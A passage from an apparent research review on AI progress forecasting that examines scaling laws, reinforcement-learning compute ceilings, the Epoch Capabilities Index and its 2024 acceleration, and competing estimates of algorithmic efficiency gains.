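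Multiple-choice scores become less predictable because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a 2% probability and the most likely wrong answer 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model gives the right answer more probability but picks the wrong one. Forecasting the score therefore also requires predicting how probability shifts among the wrong answers. Using a continuous measure, the Brier score, didn't restore the lost predictability.

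Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, took 46 tasks from an earlier study and checked whether performance followed a straight line after a simple transformation of pretraining loss. It did for 18 (39%). On the others, scores jumped, moved erratically, rose and then fell, got worse with scale, or showed no trend. Results also depended on details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, performance rose and fell in one group's models but followed a clean trend in another's. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

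Scale may still help on the 61% of tasks outside the 39% figure, since a sudden jump is also an improvement. Some failures to find a trend come from weak data. One group's models showed no trend on BoolQ, a reading test, because they covered too small a range of losses, and a trend appeared in models that covered a wider range. Lourie and colleagues also relied on only two research projects, and they allow that better methods might make scores easier to predict. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports other researchers' more encouraging finding that pretraining loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the training data stays fixed, even when the model's size and design change. However, leading developers change their data from one generation to the next.

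Defenders of a straight line can also point to averages. The researchers who first tested the 46 tasks reported that results combined across dozens of benchmarks followed clearer trends than individual results, and indices built from many benchmarks rely on this. An average is a reasonable way to judge whether AI is improving in general, but it is less useful for predicting when a takeoff will start, because that may depend on a few abilities essential to research.

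### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

So far the laws have concerned pretraining, in which a model learns from existing text. Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which has no such settled law. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time looking for one. They trained models on maths problems with checkable answers, set aside 1,000 problems, and measured how often the models solved those as training went on. The pass rate R followed an S-shaped curve,

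R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. If s = 1, a model with a tenth of C_mid has made 9% of its possible gain. Ten times more compute brings it to 50%, and another ten times to 91%. The next OOM adds only 8 points. The OOMs on either side of C_mid bring equal gains, so somebody who saw only that part of the curve would think b was constant.

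Some levelling off is unavoidable because no pass rate can exceed 100%, but the best recipe that Khatri and colleagues compared levelled off at only 61%. Calculating one layer of the network more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods that led with little compute fell behind with more. The equation also assumes a fixed model and fixed training problems, and a larger model can do much better. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) notes that a larger model in the same study matched the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A ceiling for one recipe therefore doesn't prove that AI has a ceiling, but developers have to keep finding new recipes to avoid levelling off.

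Other researchers prefer a straight line, with the pass rate rising by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared this line with a curve that levels off. Both fitted the observed results almost perfectly, with an average R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.99. Most training runs end before the curve levels off, so we would expect an excellent straight-line fit whether or not the gains eventually plateau.

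### Ord's paradox

In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord accepts that progress is smooth but argues that it takes extremely large increases in compute. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy, if accuracy means 1 divided by loss, so halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and Ord remarks that people in any other field would expect such an increase to bring a visible improvement. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed about threefold a year, but by his account they don't improve the exponent.

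He makes the same complaint about reasoning models. When OpenAI released o1, it published two graphs of the model's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition, one against training compute and one against inference compute. Both were roughly straight, but each horizontal axis was logarithmic, so equal gains in accuracy took exponentially more compute. These lines can't go on forever either, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

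The millionfold figure depends on counting total loss, including the part that nobody can remove. By the Chinchilla formula, halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute with the published exponents and about 50 times with the corrected ones. Both figures are close to the 70-fold increase between generations of GPT. Ord also points out that Hoffmann and colleagues' curve bends away from a power law, which he takes as evidence of even worse returns. However, the irreducible loss would cause some bending, since total loss can't fall below it. Neither total nor reducible loss measures intelligence, so returns that are "extremely poor" by one measure may not be by another.

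*Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, an earlier blog post, proposes reserving the phrase "diminishing returns" for results worse than the known power laws predict. By that standard, progress along the expected curve doesn't count as diminishing returns, even if it is expensive. Ord acknowledges that financial returns could grow much faster than accuracy, enough to make each larger training run worth its cost. The log-linear assumption already accounts for each gain costing more than the last, so Ord's argument bears mainly on how long developers can keep paying.

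Ord (2025) later raises a more serious problem in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, which claims that reinforcement learning helps mostly by teaching models to use longer chains of thought and brings only modest gains when answer length stays fixed. Developers pay for training once, but they pay for longer thinking with every question. Ord estimated that by October 2025, reinforcement learning compute had grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, because it started from so little. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. If he is right, a forecaster who measures b over these years will credit steady scaling for what was partly a cheap, one-time gain.

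One forecaster who helped build a later takeoff model replied that extra inference can't explain most of the progress. On METR's benchmark, GPT-4o levels off at tasks that take humans about ten minutes, however many tokens it uses, while GPT-5 gets beyond two hours, so no practical amount of extra inference would have let GPT-4o catch up on the hardest tasks. The forecaster added that abilities that are very expensive at first usually become much cheaper soon afterwards. This is a strong reply to the claim that extra inference explains most of the progress, but it doesn't show that the training gains can be repeated at the same cost.

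Very poor returns might matter less if usefulness has thresholds. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* suggests that a single query costing $100,000 might solve an open research problem that no $100 query could. Ord's argument would then hold for everyday use of AI but not for research, the use that matters for most takeoff forecasts. The writer isn't sure whether usefulness works this way, and we can't tell from the graphs of competition scores.

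### How far can anyone extrapolate?

A developer who keeps the same data, design and training method can use a scaling law to estimate the loss of a model between two sizes already trained, or somewhat beyond the largest. This lets developers compare designs on small runs before paying for a big one. The table shows how far ahead researchers have tested such predictions, with distances converted to OOMs of compute.

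| Prediction | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate of an 8-billion-parameter model in reinforcement learning (Khatri and colleagues) | 0.3 OOMs | close match |
| Pass rate of a larger model in reinforcement learning (Khatri and colleagues) | 0.45 OOMs | close match |
| Scores after up to twice the reinforcement learning compute (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*) | up to 0.3 OOMs | reliable in maths, more variable in coding and planning |

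Pretraining loss can be extrapolated further, but the predictions get worse with distance. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on Hoffmann and colleagues' data. The formula fitted well when the fit included every run. When fitted only to the smaller runs, it did much less well at predicting larger ones, which used up to 50 times the compute of the largest run in the fit (1.7 OOMs more), and its predictions got worse as the gap grew. Hoffmann and colleagues had similarly found in 2022 that lines fitted to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their results had different slopes.

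The gap in Davidson's takeoff model is about 4 orders of magnitude, and Greenblatt's worked example covers 6. Both are more than twice the range of the longest of these tests. Both scenarios also have developers changing their algorithms along the way, whereas the scaling laws were fitted with algorithms held fixed.

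## Does measured AI progress follow a straight line in compute?

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but forecasting takeoff requires predicting its ability. Researchers can instead score many models on one scale and plot the scores against training compute. Most tests cover only a short stretch of progress, because they are too hard for every model when they come out and too easy for the best models a year or two later. The *Rosetta Stone* paper by Ho and colleagues therefore combines 38 tests into one longer scale. Epoch AI uses the same approach for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score.

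Within families of models that differ mainly in size, these scores rise roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. But the best scores began to rise faster in 2024. A constant gain per tenfold increase in effective compute can explain that only if effective compute also began to grow much faster that year.

### One scale from 38 tests

The method gives each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D, and predicts the model's score on the test as

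score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the S-shaped curve of item response theory with one added parameter, α, which is high when a test's questions are all about equally hard. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88% and a model one unit below scores 12%. A model three units above scores 99.8%, which is too close to 100% to distinguish it from an even better model.

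Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores. No test covers the whole range of models, so the method links two models with no test in common through other models that share tests with both. To ensure enough overlap, they dropped any model with results on three tests or fewer. The equation fits equally well if every C and D moves up by the same amount, so they set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense about what pronouns refer to. The calculation uses neither compute nor release dates, so it doesn't assume a link between capability and compute.

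Epoch AI publishes the ECI on an easier-to-read scale, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those models scored 1.81 and 2.65 on the original scale, so one original unit is about 24 ECI points. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the current version also uses Bayesian modelling, which gives each score a range of uncertainty.

### The slope within a family

Ho and colleagues measured the slope inside the three LLaMA families because a line through all models would credit compute with some of the work of better algorithms. They fitted

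C = k · ln(F) + constant

where F is training compute in FLOP. The natural logarithm of F rises by 2.3 when F grows tenfold, so the gain per OOM is 2.3 times k. The table applies each slope to the gap of 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

| Family | k | Gain per OOM | GPT-4 to GPT-5, in OOMs | The same gap as a multiple of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.41 | 2.5 | 340 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 2.3 | 190 |
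| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 3.8 | 6,300 |
| Average | 0.168 | 0.39 | 2.7 | 520 |

GPT-5 came out 2.4 years after GPT-4. The average slope therefore implies that effective compute grew by 1.1 OOMs a year, close to the 1.2 in the toy case. The LLaMA 3.1 slope implies 1.6 OOMs a year.

A fitted slope is weak evidence that the line is straight, because each family has about four models and a gentle curve through four points looks much like a line. Epoch AI's 2026 table includes scores for LLaMA 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The first step up in size takes 0.94 OOMs more compute and adds 10 ECI points, while the second takes 0.76 OOMs more and adds only 3.5. The gain per OOM drops from about 11 points to under 5. That looks like a bend, but the 90% interval for the smallest model's score runs from 104 to 121, and the bend disappears if the true score is near the top of that range.

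The slope also differs between model families. LLaMA 2 gains 15 points over one OOM, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, while the newer and stronger LLaMA 3.1 gains about 8 points per OOM over its whole range. If this were a general pattern, b would be falling as models improve, but two families are too few to establish one. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain LLaMA 3.1's low slope. They trusted it less than the others but saw no good reason to leave it out.

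All these models score far below the best models of mid-2026, which score above 160. The largest LLaMA 3.1 model scores 129. A forecaster who applies the LLaMA slopes to future systems is extrapolating from scores between about 95 and 130.

### Three generations of GPT

Ho and colleagues also ran the fit with older models included. An early version of GPT-3 scored 1.01, GPT-4 scored 1.62 and GPT-5 scored 2.61. They mention that GPT-5 took about a fifth of Grok 4's training compute. That is roughly 10²⁶ FLOP, or five times as much as GPT-4 took. We can use these figures to compare the gains that the average slope predicts from training compute alone with the actual gains.

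| | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | 70-fold (1.8 OOMs) | 5-fold (0.7 OOMs) |
| Predicted gain from compute alone | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Actual gain | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Compute alone accounts for all of the first jump and about a quarter of the second. The first column is less reliable than the second because the GPT-3 score depends on few tests. Most of the second jump must have come from something other than training compute, such as better algorithms, better data or longer thinking. In a takeoff model, that remainder counts as algorithmic efficiency, worth another 1.9 OOMs.

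This calculation is circular in the same way as the audit's unhobbling estimate. A forecaster who infers those 1.9 OOMs from GPT-5's score can't then use that score as evidence that the line is straight.

The second jump is also larger than the first, which surprised people who remember GPT-4 as the bigger event. Ho and colleagues suggest that users saw the improvement in small steps because many notable models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

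### How much longer do the tasks get?

A gain of 0.39 units means little to anyone who hasn't studied the scale. METR's time horizon is easier to picture: it is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues fitted a line on about 60% of the models that had both measures and checked it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, used alone. The resulting formula is

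horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The formula gives a task horizon of just under 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. Each OOM of compute adds 0.39 units, which multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.39), or about 4.2. The multiplier is 5.5 with the steepest LLaMA slope and 2.8 with the flattest.

A LessWrong post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, reached a similar figure with a cruder method. The writer plotted METR's time horizons directly against Epoch AI's compute estimates and found that a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with tasks about five times as long. The line fitted only moderately well, with an R² of 0.73. Using only OpenAI's GPT models gave a better fit and a factor of 3.2, but that estimate was based on four data points.

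The title includes "kind of" because the graph doesn't separate compute from algorithms. Qwen2 72B, for instance, took about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but has a much longer horizon. It is therefore fairest to compare the graph with the slope of 0.22 that Ho and colleagues got when they fitted one line to every model with a compute estimate. That slope implies tasks 6.5 times as long per tenfold increase in compute. The estimates range from about 3 to 6.5, which is decent agreement for methods this rough.

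The writer also estimated how much compute superintelligence would take. If a weak form of superintelligence means completing a task that takes a person 100 years, the line reaches it at about 10³⁵ FLOP. Running 500,000 of the best chips of 2025 nonstop for a year would supply at most 10³¹ FLOP, enough for tasks that take a person two and a half months. The writer concluded that superintelligence was a long way off unless software or hardware broke the trend. But the trend already includes years of software improvements, and software would presumably keep improving if compute stopped growing, as one commenter pointed out. We therefore can't tell from the line how much of the remaining progress would have to come from more chips.

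Horizons also tracked release date better than they tracked compute, which the writer hadn't expected. Another commenter attributed this to METR mostly testing leading models, which cover a narrow range of compute at any one time, so differences in method obscure the effect of scale. Training good models of many sizes with the same methods would probably show a much tighter link between horizons and compute.

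### The break in 2024

Forecasters usually plot progress against time because release dates are public and compute often isn't. On the original scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. If that pace continued until October 2028, the time horizon would reach 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The formula uses 168-hour weeks, so 17 weeks is about 70 working weeks of 40 hours.

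A single straight line may not fit the data, however. Ho and colleagues used a program to find where the line should bend, and it placed the bend in April 2024. Capability grew by 0.35 units a year before then and by 0.69 a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives the change on the ECI scale as from about 8 points a year to about 15. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40% in October 2024.

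Ho and colleagues were cautious about their result. The speed-up was 1.95-fold, a little short of the doubling they had set as the threshold for an acceleration. When they ran the same procedure on simulated histories in which progress never sped up, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives better evidence. It compares how well several curves predict data held back from the fit. Three of its four measures showed faster progress: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon and an index of maths tests. Across those three, a pair of separate straight lines predicted the held-back data best.

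Epoch AI's 2026 table gives the record in more detail. GPT-5 has no interval because its score is fixed.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1 to 128.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 123.0 to 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | |
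| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Epoch AI estimates the pace since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, at 14 points a year. The trend since then has been nearly straight, with the record rising 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, so reasoning probably explains the break.

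Reasoning models can't be the whole explanation, because the break came five months before the first one. Progress among models without reasoning also seems to have sped up that spring. Their best score rose by 1.4 points in the 13 months before April 2024 and by 10 points in the 11 months after. The size of the break depends heavily on GPT-4's score, which has an uncertainty interval more than nine points wide. If its true score was 121, there was no flat year after its release and the break is much smaller. A reader of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the launch post, thought leaving out models from before 2023 was a mistake. Epoch AI has since extended the record to December 2021, but warns that the early scores are very uncertain. The score for DeepMind's Gopher, from that month, could be anywhere from 82 to 110.

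Public data may also lag behind what companies have. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic estimated that progress there had about doubled. According to the website Globaia, the benchmark trend in that assessment uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI and includes unreleased models, and METR acknowledged that the public has to take much of it on trust. Outsiders can't yet check whether the trend's slope has changed a second time.

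### Can one slope fit both speeds?

If b is constant, the pace of progress depends only on how fast effective compute grows. We can therefore use the pace of progress before and after the break to infer how fast effective compute must have grown in each period.

That requires a slope in ECI points. The average LLaMA slope is about 9 points per OOM. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a steeper slope in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* for their calculations about AI that speeds up its own development. They fitted a line to the ECI scores of many models and found that scores rise by about 6.5 points per natural-log unit of compute, or 15 points per OOM.

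| Gain per OOM | Growth needed for 8 points a year | Growth needed for 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 9 points (LLaMA families) | 0.9 OOMs a year | 1.6 OOMs a year |
| 15 points (Cunningham and colleagues) | 0.5 OOMs a year | 1.0 OOMs a year |

With either slope, effective compute has to grow nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Time horizons imply a similar speedup. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post from early 2026, estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. If each OOM of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by 4.2, effective compute growth rose from 0.8 to 1.6 OOMs a year.

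Training compute doesn't seem to have sped up like that. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010, or 0.6 to 0.7 OOMs a year, and nobody has reported that this rate doubled in 2024. On their slope, growth in training compute alone would add about 10 points a year, which is more than the measured gain before the break and less than the gain after it.

The slope of 15 points per tenfold increase in compute is probably too steep for compute alone, because it comes from comparing models from different years. In Ho and colleagues' data, a line through all models was about 30% steeper than the average within model families. The same correction would lower the 15 points to between 11 and 12, halfway between the gains for LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 on the current scale. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless treat the slope as constant, because the relationship has looked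 close to log-linear over many orders of magnitude. They would like newer data that could show whether the relationship curves, as well as how steep it is.

Defenders of a constant b can reply that training models to reason was a better algorithm, so it raised effective compute, and that the rule requires only b to stay constant, not g. That is a fair reading of 2024, and Ho and colleagues themselves call reasoning models a notable algorithmic improvement. But it makes the rule less useful for forecasting. Before the break, a forecaster with the right b and the recent growth rate would have expected 8 points a year, when the actual rate turned out to be 15. The log-linear assumption would not have helped them predict the change in g.

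Another possibility is that the new methods made the line steeper instead of lifting it. The gain from reasoning would then be larger for models with more compute, and every future OOM would bring a larger gain than the old slope predicts. Ho and colleagues wanted to test for this but didn't have enough leading models at different scales.

*METR time horizons now 10x/year* forecasts a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027 because, much as Ord argues, reinforcement learning can't keep growing so quickly once it takes up a sizable share of compute. The ECI record shows no slowdown up to June 2026.

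### Who chose the units?

Whether progress follows a straight line depends on the scale used to measure it, and the ECI is open to the same objection as IQ. According to *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, modelling assumptions determine which steps on the ECI count as equal.

Epoch AI intends the ECI to be linear, so that a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The data partly support this, because a single scale has to fit the results of 38 different tests with curves of the same S-shaped form. But the equation gives each test its own slope, α. If we gradually stretched the upper part of the scale, hard tests would cover more units, and the fit could offset most of the change by giving those tests a lower α. Predicted scores would barely change, but a straight line of ECI against log compute would now curve upwards.

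Ho and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted equally well, which shows that the exact curve hardly matters. The loophole remains, because the straight-line version also has a separate slope for every test.

The best reply to this objection is that ECI is strongly linked to time horizons, which METR measures in minutes of human work. But the link is to the logarithm of the horizon, with each doubling corresponding to about 5 ECI points on the launch scale. Epoch AI also warns that other things people care about needn't be linear in ECI points. If takeoff depends on the length of project an AI can finish, steady ECI growth already means exponential growth in that length.

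### Tests that are neither solved nor hopeless

Because designers pitch new benchmarks slightly beyond the best current models, critics suspect that steady progress mostly reflects steady work by test writers.

Joining the tests partly addresses this problem. If designers respond to faster progress with harder tests, the method gives the new tests a higher D, and models that pass them get a higher C. Ho and colleagues checked this with simulated data in which AI progress suddenly doubled in speed while tests got harder at the old rate. With moderate noise, the method detected the speedup within two or three months. The designers' habits therefore don't force the line to be straight, and the real data show a bend.

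The method probably overestimates how hard the newest tests are, because most models score near zero on them, where the S-curve is almost flat. The best models' scores depend heavily on these tests.

The choice of tests may also skew measured progress. Ho and colleagues think their collection leans towards maths and reasoning, and developers can easily train models on problems with checkable answers. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and time horizons may therefore be a shared artefact of measurement, in which case the two don't confirm each other. This suspicion is reasonable, because METR's horizons come mainly from software tasks, which also tend to have checkable answers. The acceleration could be real in maths and code but smaller in work that can't be marked automatically.

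Ho and colleagues re-estimated the yearly gain 100 times, dropping tests at random each time, and it stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of cases. They also compared recent tests on which developers publish their results with recent tests that developers ignore. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the tests with published results, which is less than three months' progress and could easily be chance. This is good evidence against crude gaming of particular tests. Neither check could detect a bias shared by all the tests, because both use only tests from the same collection.

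### One number for uneven skills

A single score summarizes the results better than one might expect, explaining 81% of the variation on tests with more than 40 results. The variation it misses includes the uneven profile of Anthropic's Claude models. In an analysis of nearly the same data, this profile showed up as a second dimension, which the analyst called "Claudiness".

The problem gets worse when the scale includes people. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human results to the data, and some tests are trivial for people but hard for models. A single difficulty score can't describe such a test, so the project scores every test-taker on four abilities instead of one. The ordinary ECI doesn't show where a median researcher would score, so it can't supply the starting point of a takeoff forecast.

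### The missing compute figures

The largest gap in the evidence is compute data, because leading developers have stopped publishing how much compute they use. When *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* appeared in 2025, Epoch AI had no estimates for OpenAI's o1 and o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 models or Anthropic's Claude 4 models, and Cunningham and colleagues still describe the data since 2024 as scarce. As a result, nobody can accurately plot progress against compute for the years in which progress nearly doubled in speed. One commenter on the LessWrong post used o3's guesses of the effective compute of OpenAI's models, but admitted that this "doesn't really make sense".

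Better disclosure would help less than it once would have, because a single compute figure now combines pretraining and reinforcement learning. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sit above the line through the older GPT models, and another commenter objected that total compute doesn't show how much went into reinforcement learning. Operations are also becoming a poor measure of effort, because in reinforcement learning a model has to write out long answers, and chips spend much of that time moving data instead of calculating. One commenter estimated that chips do only a quarter to a third as many operations per hour during this work as in pretraining.

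The available estimates can scatter widely. Grok 4 and GPT-5 came out a month apart in 2025. GPT-5 had a smaller training run, so at 15 points per tenfold increase in compute it should have scored about 10 points lower than Grok 4, but it scored 3 points higher.

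## Can the effect of compute be separated from better algorithms and data?

Comparing two models released close together is a poor way to measure algorithmic progress, because their developers may have used different methods and data, as was the case with GPT-5 and Grok 4. GPT-5 used a fifth of the training compute of Grok 4, which was released a month earlier. Treating that difference as one month of algorithmic progress would imply that a year of progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, which is implausible. Comparing models over many years avoids such results, but leading developers bought more chips, hired more researchers, collected better data and found better algorithms all at the same time, so we can't tell from history alone how much each of these raised ability.

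### One record, three explanations

Suppose the best models gain 12 points a year on some index while training compute grows by 0.7 OOMs a year. Write s for the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, also in OOMs. The log-linear assumption then gives

12 = b × (0.7 + s)

This is one equation with two unknowns, and many pairs of values solve it.

| Gain per OOM (b) | Algorithmic progress | Points a year from compute | Points a year from algorithms |
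|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2-fold a year (0.3 OOMs) | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 3-fold a year (0.5 OOMs) | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 20-fold a year (1.3 OOMs) | 4.2 | 7.8 |

All three rows predict the same score in every past year, and a longer record wouldn't show which is right as long as both inputs kept growing steadily. Their predictions differ only when one input's growth changes relative to the other's. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving as before, progress would drop to 3.6 points a year in the first row but only to 7.8 in the last.

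To choose between the rows, researchers need to compare models that used the same methods but different amounts of compute, as Ho, Denain and colleagues did with the LLaMA families, or models from different dates that used the same compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on the MMLU exam questions. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led both the 2024 and the 2025 studies of algorithmic progress, uses this pair to estimate that efficiency grew 2- to 5-fold a year. Such pairs are rare, and nobody has trained a model ten times the size of GPT-4 with the methods of 2023 to test the effect of scale alone.

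Without enough of these comparisons, researchers have to make assumptions. In the 2024 study, Ho and his co-authors assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given date. If the developers with the most compute also had the best methods, the fit would attribute some of the gains from better algorithms to compute and underestimate the rate of algorithmic progress. If small models were included in the data only when their methods were unusually good, the fit would overestimate that rate. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at METR, argued that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the published one. Ho concedes that this argument is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

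### What the estimates hold fixed

Every estimate of algorithmic progress holds performance fixed, but researchers measure performance in very different ways. Some use a model's ability to predict text. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.6-fold a year. Others use test scores, which also reflect some gains from training after pretraining. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker fitted a statistical model to test scores in 2025 and estimated a rate of about threefold a year.

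The highest figures come from Aaron Scher's *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025). Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. He grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score level, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The compute needed fell by between 2-fold and 30,000-fold a year, depending on the score level. The median was 16-fold, and an average weighted by his own judgement was 57-fold.

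| Estimate | Level held fixed | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | text prediction | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | capability, mostly from pretraining | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, highest-scoring models | combined test score | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, most efficient models | combined test score | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
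| Scher | score on a benchmark index | 16- to 57-fold | 2 to 200 (his own forecast) |

The range in the first row is wider than the one in the original paper because Ho recalculated it with newer data.

Scher measured catch-up, or how quickly a later developer can repeat what a leading developer has done. Catching up is easier than leading because the follower knows the goal is possible and can train on the leader's output. A takeoff forecast depends instead on how much algorithmic progress improves the best models when compute stays the same. Using Scher's 16-fold figure in the toy case would raise g from 1.2 to 1.9 OOMs a year, but that increase would be based on evidence about catch-up.

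Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that two inefficient models, Grok 3 and the largest LLaMA 3.1, accounted for the result. When Scher removed both, the average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and Shah withdrew the claim. His other objections are stronger. Developers increasingly train for the benchmarks themselves, and reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more compute to answer each question. Shah still agreed that threefold a year was too slow a rate for catch-up.

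After reviewing these estimates, Ho guesses that efficiency grows about tenfold a year when post-training is included. He gives an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50, but says his answer might change from day to day.

### Gains that grow with scale

Every estimate in the table treats algorithmic progress as one multiplier that is the same for small and large models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training old and new designs instead of collecting other people's results.

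The researchers began with a small modern transformer and replaced one component at a time with an older version, measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, gives a factor of 21.7, but comparing the complete modern model directly with an LSTM showed a gain of 7.9. Some of the improvements evidently overlap, so a developer who already has one gets less from the next.

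They then trained three designs at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and fitted a power law to the reducible loss of each. The error fell with compute to the power 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a transformer with the components of 2017, and 0.093 for a modern one. The two transformers have nearly parallel lines, so the improvements made since 2017 act much like a constant multiplier. The LSTM's line is flatter. To reach a reducible loss of 3.4, it needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer, and to reach 2.5 it needed 29 times as much. The ratio of the exponents is 1.39, so one more OOM of compute helps the transformer as much as 1.39 OOMs would help the LSTM. (In the comparison that Davidson's reviewer cited, the ratio was 1.18.)

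Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to 1.3×10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold |
| Balancing model size and data as Hoffmann and colleagues advised | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The first two gains grow with scale, and together they make up 88% of the total, measured in orders of magnitude. At the scale of the small experiments, all known improvements combined, including rough estimates for better data, give a gain of less than 100-fold, whereas Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023. According to Gundlach, much of that larger gain came from using more compute with two good ideas, and less came from a steady supply of new ones.

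However, the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the extrapolation to the 2023 figure spans at least four OOMs. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger, and the lines still fit the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. Few people have tried to scale LSTMs well, so better settings might also narrow the gap. Ho points out that models recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms can't explain.

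Other evidence suggests that scale matters even more than Gundlach and colleagues estimated. They counted mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies, one that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The studies disagree widely about the size of the gain, but both found that it rises with compute.

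### Why one axis no longer works

Multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency makes sense only if efficiency doesn't depend on compute. Suppose a developer keeps the same transformer design and raises training compute from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. Effective compute has grown by 4 OOMs measured against the transformer, but by 4 × 1.39, or about 5.6, measured against an LSTM. The extra 1.6 OOMs look like algorithmic progress, even though the design hasn't changed.

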